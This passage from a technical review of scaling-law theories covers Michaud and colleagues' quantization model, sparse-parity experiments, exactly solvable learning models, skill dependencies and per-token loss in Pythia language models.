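Percolation has also been proposed to explain how a large language model learns a pattern from its prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by stepping at random from one word to a neighbouring one. The model had to continue the list with a valid neighbour.

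The probability the model assigned to valid neighbours rose slowly at first and then faster. The turning point came later for larger grids, and its position followed a power law. Around the same time, the model's internal representations of the words took on the shape of the grid. Two simple formulas for memorising words from the prompt did not reproduce the accuracy curve. Park and colleagues suggest percolation as a possible explanation but call the analogy "still loose". They say a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ at least a hundredfold.

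*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a simpler explanation from Arditi, who analyzed the same model and identified attention heads that look up earlier occurrences of a word and what came after them. As the prompt gets longer, these heads gather more information about which words follow which. Arditi argues that this fully accounts for the transition, without the model working out the grid as a whole. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that even when models did form an internal map, they often could not use it flexibly.

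These experiments concern learning from a prompt, while the graph models are about training. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for thresholds in saved versions of Pythia. In a large random graph, the threshold hardly varies from one random sample of text to another, so different runs should gain an ability at nearly the same time. But the timing varied in Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia runs, which were not designed to test this, so something other than the amount of data must have affected it. The task was simple repetition, however, so the result may not carry over to composite skills.

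## How can many sudden gains add up to a smooth loss curve?

The graph models predict sudden change at a few large thresholds. In the quantization model, each quantum causes its own sudden change, but most of these changes affect so few predictions that the average loss hardly moves.

### The three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues start from three hypotheses, which they describe as informal conjectures:

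- Many prediction problems break down into separate quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. Scale only adds more quanta from the same ordered list, so the loss depends on how many the model has learned.
- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

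In the formula for use frequencies, the j-th most used quantum helps on a share

p(j) = j^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

of all predictions. The constant ζ(α+1) is the sum of j^−(α+1) over all j, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. If α is 0.4, the value in Michaud and colleagues' main experiment, the constant is about 3.11. The most used quantum then helps on 32% of predictions, the tenth on 1.3% and the thousandth on 0.002%.

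### From use frequencies to the average loss

The derivation assumes that every prediction is monogenic, which means that it depends on just one quantum. The average loss on the predictions that depend on a given quantum is b until the model learns it and a afterwards. After the first n quanta, the average loss over all predictions is

L = a + (b − a) × (p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …).

The sum in the last bracket is the share of predictions that depend on quanta the model lacks. Approximating this sum by an integral gives

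L − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α.

The left-hand side is the reducible loss. For a language model, it is the excess entropy if the model predicts as well as possible wherever it has the right quantum. The next table shows what happens when α is 0.4.

| Quanta learned (n) | Predictions that need an unlearned quantum | Cut in reducible loss from the next quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 18% |
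| 10 | 31% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.04% |

Each new quantum immediately cuts the loss from b to a on the predictions that use it, no matter how many quanta the model already has. Later quanta are used less often, so each one lowers the average loss by less. After n quanta, the next one removes about α/n of the reducible loss, and beyond the first hundred quanta these steps are too small to see on a plotted curve. They still add up. With α = 0.4, ten times more quanta cut the reducible loss by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

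The power law may not be exact if a and b vary between quanta. Suppose each quantum is for predicting one particular word, and a model without it assigns the word a probability based only on how common it is. The loss is then higher for rare words, with b = −ln p(j). Michaud and colleagues show that this adds a logarithmic term to the power law, which matters a good deal until n is very large. With α = 0.4 and a = 0, going from 100 to 1,000 quanta would cut the loss only about 1.9-fold. The power law is exact again if learning a quantum instead multiplies the probability of the right word by a fixed factor.

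### What parameters, data and training steps buy

Deriving a scaling law from the quantization model also requires a rule for how many quanta a network can learn with a given amount of a resource. Michaud and colleagues propose separate rules for parameters, data and training steps.

To relate loss to parameter count, the quantization model assumes that every quantum takes up the same capacity, C parameters. A network with N parameters can then hold N/C quanta, and its reducible loss is proportional to N^−α.

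The result does not require every quantum to take the same capacity. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that the exponent stays the same if the number of parameters each quantum needs varies at random around a fixed mean. Doubling that mean would raise the reducible loss by about 32% at every model size (for α = 0.4) without changing the exponent. The exponent does change if rarer quanta systematically need more parameters. For example, if the number a quantum needs grew in proportion to its rank, n quanta would need a number of parameters proportional to n², and the exponent would fall to α/2.

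For training data, the assumption is a threshold. A network learns a quantum if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Among D examples, about D × p(j) use quantum j, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D × p(n) = τ. Since p(n) is proportional to n^−(α+1), this gives

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and L − a ∝ D^(−α/(α+1)).

Suppose τ is 1,000 and α is 0.4. A model then learns about 62 quanta from a million examples and about 320 from ten million, 5.2 times as many. The share of predictions that need an unlearned quantum falls from 15% to 8%, so the reducible loss falls by a factor of 1.9. Learning ten times as many quanta would take 25 times as much data, because a quantum ten times further down the list is 25 times rarer.

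Many language models see each training example only once, so the number of training steps, S, may limit them. Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used, because a quantum used half as often contributes half as much to each parameter update. If the first quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T × n^(α+1), and the loss exponent is again α/(α+1).

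| Ten times more | Assumption | Quanta learned | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | equal capacity per quantum | 10 times more | falls 2.5-fold |
| Training examples | τ examples per quantum | 5.2 times more | falls 1.9-fold |
| Training steps | time inverse to frequency | 5.2 times more | falls 1.9-fold |

All three exponents depend on the single number α, so anyone who measures one of them on language models can predict the other two.

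These rules apply when only one resource is scarce. In Michaud and colleagues' version, the scarcer resource alone sets the number of quanta, so if there is only enough data to learn 320, a network with room for 3,200 does no better than one with room for 320. They concede that in practice, larger networks also learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces the hard limit with a smooth formula in which parameters and data jointly determine the number of quanta. The three hypotheses motivate this formula but do not imply it.

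### Hutter's memorising learner

The data exponent is older than the quantization model. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived it from an even simpler model, which Michaud and colleagues consider arguably the closest earlier work to theirs. Each example has one feature, such as a word, which fully determines its label. The learner stores every labelled feature it sees and makes an error only when it meets a new one. After D examples, the expected error is

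p(1)(1 − p(1))^D + p(2)(1 − p(2))^D + …

For each feature, p(j) is the chance that it comes up next, and (1 − p(j))^D is the chance that it was missing from all D earlier examples. If the frequencies follow the same power law as above, the error is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

Hutter's learner needs one example per feature, while a network in the quantization model needs τ examples. When τ is large, chance affects the result less. If a training set is expected to contain one example of a feature, there is a 37% chance that it contains none. If it is expected to contain 1,000, the actual number will typically be within about 3% of that. Michaud and colleagues also cover parameters and training steps, which Hutter left out, and test their model on neural networks.

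Hutter's analysis shows that how the error falls depends heavily on the power law in the frequencies. If there are only ten features, all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, which is much faster than researchers have measured on large networks.

The power law also eventually fails if the list of features is finite. Hutter tested the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book. The error followed a power law reasonably well for a while, then fell faster because the text has a finite number of different words. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the scaling. He does not know whether the link between the two exponents holds outside this model.

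### The parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data with the structure it assumes. The task, multitask sparse parity, consists of 500 subtasks on strings of bits (0s and 1s). The parity of a set of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each subtask has its own three positions in a string of 100 task bits, and the network has to give the parity of the bits there. Subtask 2, for instance, might use bits 7, 31 and 90. The input also includes 500 control bits, exactly one of which is 1, to indicate which subtask to solve.

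Partial success is almost impossible on a parity task. A network that relies on two of the right bits and one wrong one still fails half the time, the same as guessing. There are 161,700 possible sets of three positions, and the error rate for a wrong set doesn't reveal whether any of its positions are right.

The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps, with fresh examples at each step. To study the effect of data, they also trained a sufficiently wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

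The loss on each subtask stayed flat at first and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency, so the average loss over all the subtasks fell smoothly. Similarly, each subtask had a rough threshold in the number of parameters or training examples, below which networks failed at it and above which they succeeded. The results for parameters were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting weights influence which subtasks it learns.

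The experiment shows that many sudden gains can produce a smooth scaling law in a real neural network, but it does not show that language works this way. Michaud and colleagues built the separate subtasks and the power law into the data. They also made every example depend on one subtask, and chose a kind of puzzle that a network can hardly partly solve. They did not determine in advance whether the network would learn the subtasks suddenly and in order of frequency.

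### Where the exponents did not fit

The measured exponents differ from the predicted ones. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned when its loss fell below 0.1 bits (guessing gives 1 bit). The number of training steps needed scaled as the subtask's frequency to the power −0.81, rather than the −1 assumed in the theory. A subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as many steps instead of ten times. The overall loss also fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

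Michaud and colleagues link the two discrepancies, since learning rare subtasks faster makes the loss curve steeper. This explains only part of the gap. With learning times proportional to frequency to the power −0.81, the model predicts a step exponent of 0.4/(0.81 × 1.4), or about 0.35.

The limited number of subtasks may explain some of the rest. The formula assumes an endless list of quanta, but a network that has learned all 500 subtasks has no reducible loss left. The curve therefore has to bend downwards before that point, as Hutter's did. In the model, going from 10 to 100 learned subtasks out of 500 would cut the loss 4.1-fold, compared with 2.5-fold for an endless list.

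Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of α and found more deviations. The parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. They suggest that a network's size may affect both how much it can hold and how well training works. For small α, the data exponent was well above its predicted value. They had measured each network when its average loss on new examples was lowest, but the loss on some subtasks dropped only after that. When they counted these subtasks too, the number of subtasks learned was roughly proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted.

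The experiment therefore supports the mechanism better than it supports the formulas. The threshold for data held up fairly well. The assumption about learning time was the weakest, and Michaud and colleagues had not explained how training would make it true.

### Why each drop follows a plateau

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) gave such an account in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They replaced the network with a model of the parity task that they could solve exactly. The model has a built-in function for each subtask, which gives the right answer on that subtask and zero on all others. Training only adjusts how strongly the model uses each function. This strength is the product of two parameters, just as a signal in a two-layer network is multiplied by one weight and then another.

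The product is the reason for the plateau. Each parameter grows at a rate proportional to the other one, so while both are close to zero, neither grows much. As they get larger, they speed each other up. Growth stops when the strength reaches its target and no error remains. With r for the strength as a fraction of its target and r₀ for its starting value,

r = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) × e^(−c p(j) S)),

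where c depends on the learning rate and the size of the target. The curve is S-shaped. If r₀ is one millionth, the strength needs 65% of its total learning time to reach 5% of the target and only the remaining 35% to go from there to 95%.

In this formula, frequency and training steps appear only as a product, so a subtask that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed, as Michaud and colleagues had assumed about learning time. The exponents for parameters, data and steps are the same as theirs. Nam and colleagues add one for computation, defined as parameters times steps. With the best balance between the two, the reducible loss is proportional to computation to the power −α/(α+2). For α = 0.4 and ten times more computation, the best balance is 2.6 times more parameters and 3.8 times more steps, which reduces this loss only about 1.5-fold.

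The quantization model describes training as completing one skill before beginning the next. Nam and colleagues show that their model behaves like this if the starting strengths are small enough. For any fixed starting strength, however, later skills overlap, because the gaps between them shrink relative to the time each one takes. If α is 0.4 and r₀ is one millionth, only the first two skills reach 95% before the next one reaches 5%. When the 100th skill reaches 5%, the 26 skills before it are still between 5% and 95%. This overlap doesn't change the exponent, but it means that many skills are partly learned at any given moment.

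### From the solvable model to real networks

A real network has no ready-made functions and must discover which bits matter, so Nam and colleagues fitted one constant for each resource on small networks trained on a single subtask. These networks learned about 22 times more slowly than the solvable model. They needed four hidden neurons and about 800 examples to learn the subtask, and the 800 is in effect a measurement of τ for this task. With these constants, the model predicted fairly well when networks trained on five subtasks would learn each one.

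Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five subtasks, with α = 0.9. The time a skill took to appear was proportional to its rank to the power α+1, and so inversely proportional to its frequency. This agrees with the theory better than the exponent of −0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured, but it is a weaker test. The most common of the five subtasks was only about 21 times as frequent as the rarest, whereas the ratio was about 6,000 in Michaud and colleagues' experiment, which used 500 subtasks and α = 0.4. Nam and colleagues also recorded when a skill first appeared, while Michaud and colleagues recorded when the network had mastered it.

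The difference in optimisers may also have contributed to the discrepancy. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, which enlarges the updates to parameters with small gradients and so could speed up the learning of rare subtasks. Nam and colleagues trained their two-layer networks with plain gradient descent when they measured learning times.

The real networks differed from the solvable model in other ways:

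- They took longer to finish learning a skill. A network uses several hidden neurons for one parity, each with its own S-shaped curve, and the slowest neurons delay the end.
- Their dependence on data was more abrupt. With half of the 800 examples, the solvable model reaches 29% of full strength, while a network stays closer to zero.
- In a few runs, small networks used their neurons for a rarer subtask and neglected a more common one.

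The solvable model also treats skills as independent. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed a "domino effect" in networks trained on sparse parity, in which some skills start to improve just as others are completed. The effect appeared both when subtasks differed in frequency and when one depended on another. If a network starts learning a skill only after it has learned another, the skill's frequency alone does not determine when the network learns it.

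*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result without ready-made functions. It analyses a two-layer network trained to imitate another two-layer network, which has many neurons of unequal importance. The trained network learns each of these neurons abruptly, at very different times, but its total loss follows a smooth power law. This makes it less likely that the smooth sum is peculiar to parity puzzles, although the inputs here are random numbers, which are no closer to language than the puzzles are.

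None of these derivations lets us infer sudden gains from a smooth scaling law. In Nam and colleagues' model, the exponent for steps follows from the fact that rarer skills go through the same curve more slowly, and the shape of that curve hardly matters. If the model used one parameter per skill instead of a product of two, the error on each skill would shrink exponentially from the first step, with no plateau or sudden drop. The total would still have the exponent α/(α+1), for the same reason that Hutter's learner does. A measured exponent can therefore support the claim that skills have power-law frequencies, but it cannot show that a model learns each skill suddenly.

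### Progress during the plateau

A flat loss curve can hide steady progress. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on single parity puzzles. In almost all the networks, the error stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then fell quickly, as it might if training searched at random until it found the right bits.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the explanation that training is a random search. Some random searches would get lucky and finish early, but none of a million training runs finished close to the start. Training time depended mainly on the network's starting weights and very little on the random order of the examples. It also grew with the number of relevant bits, whereas a blind search through all possible weights would take as long for two relevant bits as for four.

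They found that the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the start, and they proved this under certain conditions. Each step strengthens the connections to the relevant bits a little, long before the network's answers improve. For an idealised network and long inputs, they proved that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the time until the network solves the puzzle.

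The progress is visible in the network's weights. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily during the plateau, and it changed differently when they trained the network on random labels, where there was nothing to learn.

It is hard to say what "discrete" means in the quantization model, because a network's answers can improve suddenly while its weights change gradually. For example, two networks may both guess on a subtask when one has just started training and the other is about to solve it. In the model, both are in the same state because neither has learned the quantum. Yet the second network has already made most of the weight changes it needs, and with a little more training it will solve the subtask while the first still guesses.

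Even in these explanations, suddenness is a matter of degree. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), another attempt to explain sudden learning and smooth scaling laws together, points out that a transition can be smooth for every finite value of some parameter and become sharp only in the limit. In Nam and colleagues' formula, that parameter is the starting strength, and the climb gets sharper as it shrinks but never becomes a true jump. The climb from 5% to 95% takes up 60% of the learning time if the starting strength is a thousandth of the target, 35% if it is a millionth, and 19% if it is a trillionth.

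Capacity raises a similar difficulty. In Nam and colleagues' model, a subtask that needs four hidden neurons gets half its full strength if the network has only two to spare, so the quantum can be divided even though it is defined as indivisible.

Hidden progress matters little for the scaling law, because the derivation depends only on when the loss on each subtask falls, which hidden progress does not change. It matters more for the claim that a network's knowledge consists of separate units that are either present or absent. The researchers knew the units in the parity task because they had designed them, but they would first have to find the units in a language model. An ability could then look discrete or gradual depending on whether they examined the model's answers or its weights.

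## What does the quantization model say about skills that depend on other skills?

The quantization model treats all quanta as independent of one another, like the 500 parity subtasks. When a network learns a quantum depends only on how often the quantum is used, not on what else the network has learned. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might make more sense to place the quanta in a hierarchical graph, in which some depend on others. To cover composite skills, the model needs a rule for how several quanta act together on one task, and it may also need one for how learning one quantum affects the learning of another.

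### Tasks that need several quanta

The simplest rule is that a model succeeds at a task only if it has learned every quantum the task needs. Since models learn quanta in a fixed order, success depends only on the rarest one. Suppose a task needs the 50th, the 2,000th and the 300,000th quantum. A model fails at the task until it has learned 300,000 quanta, and learning the 50th and 2,000th brings no visible progress.

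The average over many composite tasks behaves differently. Suppose each task needs m quanta, drawn independently in proportion to their use frequencies. The chance that a model with n quanta has learned any one of them is

F(n) ≈ 1 − n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)),

and the chance that it has learned all m is F(n)^m. The table uses α = 0.083, the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for the loss of the Pythia models. This calculation is an illustration and not a published result.

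| Quanta learned (n) | Tasks with one quantum | Two quanta | Five quanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 46% | 21% | 2% |
| A million | 70% | 49% | 16% |
| A billion | 83% | 69% | 39% |
| A trillion | 90% | 82% | 60% |

Each task still switches on at a single point, but these points are spread over many orders of magnitude. Half of the one-quantum tasks use one of roughly the first 2,400 quanta, while half of the five-quantum tasks need at least one quantum beyond the 28-billionth. The average score on many such tasks would therefore improve slowly and smoothly, even with all-or-nothing scoring. The spread depends heavily on α. With α = 0.4, as in the parity experiment, success on five-quantum tasks would rise from 14% when the model has learned ten quanta to 77% when it has learned a thousand.

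Once failures are rare, a task with m quanta fails about m times as often as a task with one. To do as well on five-quantum tasks as it did on one-quantum tasks, a model must cut its failure rate about fivefold, much as in Arora and Goyal's theory. This takes 56 times as many quanta if α = 0.4, and about 260 million times as many if α = 0.083.

The rule also assumes that a model that has learned the necessary quanta can use them together without learning anything more. Balesni and colleagues' models had learned both facts in a chain but could not combine them without writing out their reasoning. If combining quanta requires a separate quantum, the model can do the task only once it has learned that one too.

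### Sudden and gradual tasks

Michaud and colleagues use the learning order to explain why performance improves gradually with scale on some tasks and suddenly on others. An earlier survey of language-model tests had called these two patterns "linearity" and "breakthroughness". In the quantization model, performance improves suddenly if the task depends on one quantum, or on several close together in the order, and gradually if the task's quanta are widely spread.

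For example, one task might use the quanta ranked 1,000, 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million, while another might use five quanta ranked between 900,000 and 1,100,000. If each quantum adds a fifth of the score, the first task gains 20 points at each of these ranks. The second goes from zero to full marks while the number of quanta grows by only 22%.

This explanation works only if each quantum improves the score by itself. Under the all-parts rule, the score on the first task would stay at zero until the model learned the ten-millionth quantum, and then it would jump as well. Spreading out the quanta makes progress gradual when the score counts partial success, as the probability of the right word does, or when a test mixes questions that need different quanta.

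The account is also hard to refute, because any smooth curve could come from quanta that are far apart in rank, and any jump could come from quanta that are close together. To test it, researchers would have to identify a task's quanta and their ranks without looking at the curve.

### Learning one skill after another

Even when two skills have unrelated content, learning one can affect when a network learns the other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long it would take if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network began improving quickly on the rarer task just as it finished learning the common one (the domino effect mentioned earlier).

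They trace the effect to the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to update the parameters. In plain gradient descent, a rare task contributes little to each update, so the network learns it slowly. Adam, a more common choice, rescales each parameter's update. SignGD, a special case of Adam, uses the gradient only for direction and moves every parameter the same distance.

With SignGD, the common task determines almost all the update directions while the network still makes errors on it. Once the network has learned that task, its gradient nearly vanishes. The rare task then determines the directions, and the network still takes full-size steps. In a simplified model with two tasks, the rarer one never took more than about twice as long to learn under SignGD, however rare it was. Under plain gradient descent, its learning time was inversely proportional to its frequency, and Adam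 was in between.

Ziming Liu and colleagues describe this competition with an equation for u(j), the part of skill j that the network has yet to learn:

du(j)/dt = −η p(j) u(j) / (p(1)u(1) + p(2)u(2) + … + N₀).

Here p(j) is the skill's frequency and η sets the overall speed. The skills share a fixed amount of progress per step, and each skill's share depends on its frequency and on how much of it remains to be learned. N₀ is the progress wasted, for example because of noise in the gradients.

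If nothing is wasted, N₀ is zero. Adding up the equations for all skills then shows that the total of the u(j) falls at the constant rate η. Completing a skill lowers this total by 1, so the number of completed skills, n, is proportional to the number of training steps, S. Ziming Liu and colleagues also derive this from an even simpler "Domino model", in which each skill is so much more common than the next that the network learns them strictly one at a time, and each takes the same time.

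In the original quantization model, n is proportional to S^(1/(α+1)). The two assumptions lead to different scaling laws:

| With α = 0.4 and ten times more steps | Quanta learned | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Time inverse to frequency | 5.2 times more | falls 1.9-fold |
| Equal time per skill | 10 times more | falls 2.5-fold |

The equation covers both cases. When the remaining skills are so rare that N₀ is much larger than the rest of the denominator, each skill's learning speed is again proportional to its frequency. Ziming Liu and colleagues found that N₀ was larger with noisier gradients, smaller batches of examples and higher learning rates.

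They then returned to the 500-subtask parity experiment and trained networks with four settings of Adam. For the settings that worked best, the exponents for training steps tended to lie between the two predictions. The effect may therefore partly explain why Michaud and colleagues' networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected.

Another of their experiments suggests that networks learn skills one after another because the skills share parameters. Networks had to square two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99% of the examples. Ordinary networks learned the two squares one after the other, but networks with a separate part for each number did not.

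Nam and colleagues have a different explanation for why a theory of independent skills works as well as it does. They speculate that the parameters useful for common skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones. The network would then learn its skills in separate stages that hardly interact, with each stage repeating the same process more slowly than the last. In both explanations, the network learns more common skills first. In Ziming Liu and colleagues' account, a skill's timing also depends on how many other skills come before it.

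### Skills that build on other skills

A network may also start learning a skill late because the skill depends on earlier ones. Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a network on 32-bit strings with three equally frequent tasks: finding the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The third parity can be computed from the first two. The network began to learn the third task right after it had mastered the others.

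This sequence alone does not prove dependence, because four-bit parity is harder and the network might start learning it late anyway. They therefore replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as hard but unrelated to the other two. The network learned this version much later, so it must have relied partly on the first two tasks to learn the original third one.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a larger version of the task called compositional multitask sparse parity. Control bits still indicate which subtask to solve, but several can be on at once. The network then has to give the parity of all the bits that belong to those subtasks, and no two subtasks share bits.

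The main experiment used 64 task bits and four simple subtasks of four bits each. The composite subtask switched on all four control bits and required the parity of all 16 relevant bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has already learned to compute the four simple parities only has to find the parity of those four values.

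Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal amounts of all five subtasks, and another 40 on the composite alone. Within two billion examples, 27 of the first group learned the composite, most of them within 200 million, while none of the second group did.

The quantization model predicts the opposite, because removing the simple subtasks raised the composite task's share of the training data from 20% to 100%. If learning time depended only on frequency, the networks would have learned the composite task five times faster.

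The all-parts rule does not explain this result either. It describes which quanta a model needs to succeed, but not how the parts help a network learn the combination. Liao and colleagues' idealised learner comes closer to explaining the result, because it can learn from a text only when it already has most of the skills the text requires.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggest that the first hidden layer computes the simple parities and the second combines them. In support of this, networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. But 19 is still far more than none, and these networks had no second hidden layer to combine the results, so practice on the simple subtasks must also help in some other way.

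The experiment shows that dependence between skills can matter enormously, but it does not show how often this happens. Parity is an extreme case because knowing some of the relevant bits is useless without the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that narrow training works in many fields, such as self-driving cars, which do not have to learn from a broad collection of text first.

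They also found that skills with no logical connection can be hard to separate inside a network. They trained networks on two unrelated groups of subtasks, each with three simple parities and their composite. They then removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first composite with a little more training. They could often partly restore the second composite as well. This overlap, which varied with the random starting weights, is a problem for the assumption that every quantum takes up its own fixed share of the parameters.

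### The order of learning in language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Emmy Liu and colleagues looked for a similar order in the pretraining of language models. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, with component skills before the skills that combine them, even though nobody arranges the training text that way.

They list nine open models from four families: OLMo-2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo-3 (7 billion), Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project (7 billion each), and Pythia (410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion). They tested about 20 versions of each, saved during up to the first trillion tokens of training.

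The 53 simple tasks included copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital and doing short calculations. The 38 composite tasks combined such operations, for example translating "hola" into English and reversing the letters to get "olleh". In the main analysis, a task counted as learned at the first saved version of the model that got more than 80% of the answers right.

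The models learned copying first, then simple operations on letters, finding facts in a passage and resolving easy pronouns, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally calculations with several steps and harder reasoning. The average rank correlation of 0.81 given earlier (1 means the same order and 0 no relation) covers 45 pairs of models, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.93. The pairs come from the nine models and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, although Crystal's training data contained much more code.

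The agreement depends on how one defines learning. When Emmy Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They argue that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its best score while still being bad at the task. But the fixed threshold may exaggerate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, so shared failures also counted as agreement.

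Language models can learn skills in a consistent order even if the skills don't depend on each other. If the same skills are common in every large collection of text, the original quantization model predicts a similar order for all language models.

The earlier comparison of composites with their parts is a more direct test. The composite came after its parts in 54 cases, before one part in 19 and before both in three. If every composite had two parts and the order were random, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times. The parts therefore tend to come first, but there are many exceptions.

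Even the 54 cases are weak evidence that models need the parts to learn the whole. Some may be ties, because a part and its composite can both emerge between two saved versions. The scoring also favours parts. A model that gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, independently, gets both right only 64% of the time, so it passes the threshold on the parts and fails on the composite. Frequency also favours parts, since any text that uses a combination of skills uses each of them. The parity experiments avoided this last problem by making the tasks equally frequent.

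The exceptions are harder to reconcile with the all-parts rule, which doesn't allow a composite to come before any of its parts. The three composites that came before both parts all involved first letters, perhaps because many French and English words begin alike, so a model can often guess the first letter of a translation without knowing the whole word. Emmy Liu and colleagues stress that the components reflect how they built the tasks, and that a model may solve the tasks in another way.

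They also tried to predict the learning curves of composite tasks. For each task, they averaged the model's internal representations over prompts it answered correctly. They then estimated a composite task's curve from the curves of tasks with similar representations. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation over training, depending on the model.

When the predictions were based only on simple tasks, the average error grew for every model. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it rose from 7 to 21 percentage points of accuracy. For most models, the predicted curves still had roughly the right shape but were too high or too low. Composite tasks therefore share something that their parts do not show, which fits the idea that combining is partly a skill in its own right.

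### Can use frequency still forecast a skill?

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a future ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. The calculation is simple in the original model. If a quantum helps on one prediction in ten million, and a network needs 1,000 examples of it, the network will learn it after about ten billion predictions.

The parts of a composite skill are at least as common as the composite, but that doesn't guarantee that a model will have learned them by the time it has seen enough examples of the combination. In compositional parity, every composite example uses all four simple parities, yet networks trained only on such examples did not learn the composite. A forecaster would need to know how often a skill appears in examples from which the model can learn it, and that depends on what the model already knows.

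Waiting times can also add up. Suppose a skill is common enough for a model to learn in 10,000 training steps, but the model must first learn a rarer skill that takes 50,000. It then learns the common skill after 60,000 steps, six times as many as that skill's frequency alone would suggest. In one simulation by Ziming Liu and colleagues, three skills formed a chain of dependencies that began with the rarest and ended with the most common. The simulated network learned them in that order, the reverse of what their frequencies alone would suggest.

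A skill's frequency also doesn't reliably predict how early a model can learn it. The domino effect can speed up the learning of rare skills, and practice on related skills can make a hard skill much easier to learn.

Frequency is still a reasonable guide to the order in which models learn skills that are about equally hard and have similar prerequisites. The parity networks learned their independent subtasks roughly in order of frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists frequency as one of several explanations for the order of learning, alongside domino effects and prerequisites that come from broad training. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, so it is rarely possible to tell from an observed order which ones apply.

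A better forecast would need the graph of dependencies as well as the frequencies. Ziming Liu and colleagues can calculate learning curves from a known graph, but they describe working out the graph from the curves as extremely challenging. A method called Skill-It measures dependence directly. It links skill A to skill B if training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. The method requires separate training data for each skill, so it cannot reveal the prerequisites of an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

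## Do real language models learn in discrete steps?

Nobody has a list of the quanta in ordinary text, so the evidence from real language models is indirect. Most of it concerns whether the loss on individual tokens drops suddenly and whether a model can have part of an ability.

### The loss on single tokens

Average loss can't show whether a model learns in discrete steps, so Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens from The Pile, the text collection used to train them. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding those used to convert tokens into internal representations and back.

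The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it dropped at several. Michaud and colleagues judged this by inspecting many curves, so there is no figure for the share of tokens on which the loss dropped suddenly.

With only seven model sizes, it is also hard to tell a sudden drop in loss from a gradual one. Each model has on average 2.6 times as many parameters as the next smaller one, so a loss that fell gradually while the model doubled in size could look like a single drop. A few separate drops at neighbouring sizes could also look like steady progress.

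In the parity experiment, losses form two groups, at about 1 bit and close to zero. Across all tokens in Pythia, losses near zero were the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but the other losses were widely spread instead of forming a second group. Most of the average loss came from tokens with a loss of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,024.

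This doesn't rule out quanta, because tokens differ in how much of their loss is unavoidable. Even if every token had one high and one low level of loss, those levels would vary between tokens, so the two groups would overlap.

### Tokens that need several quanta

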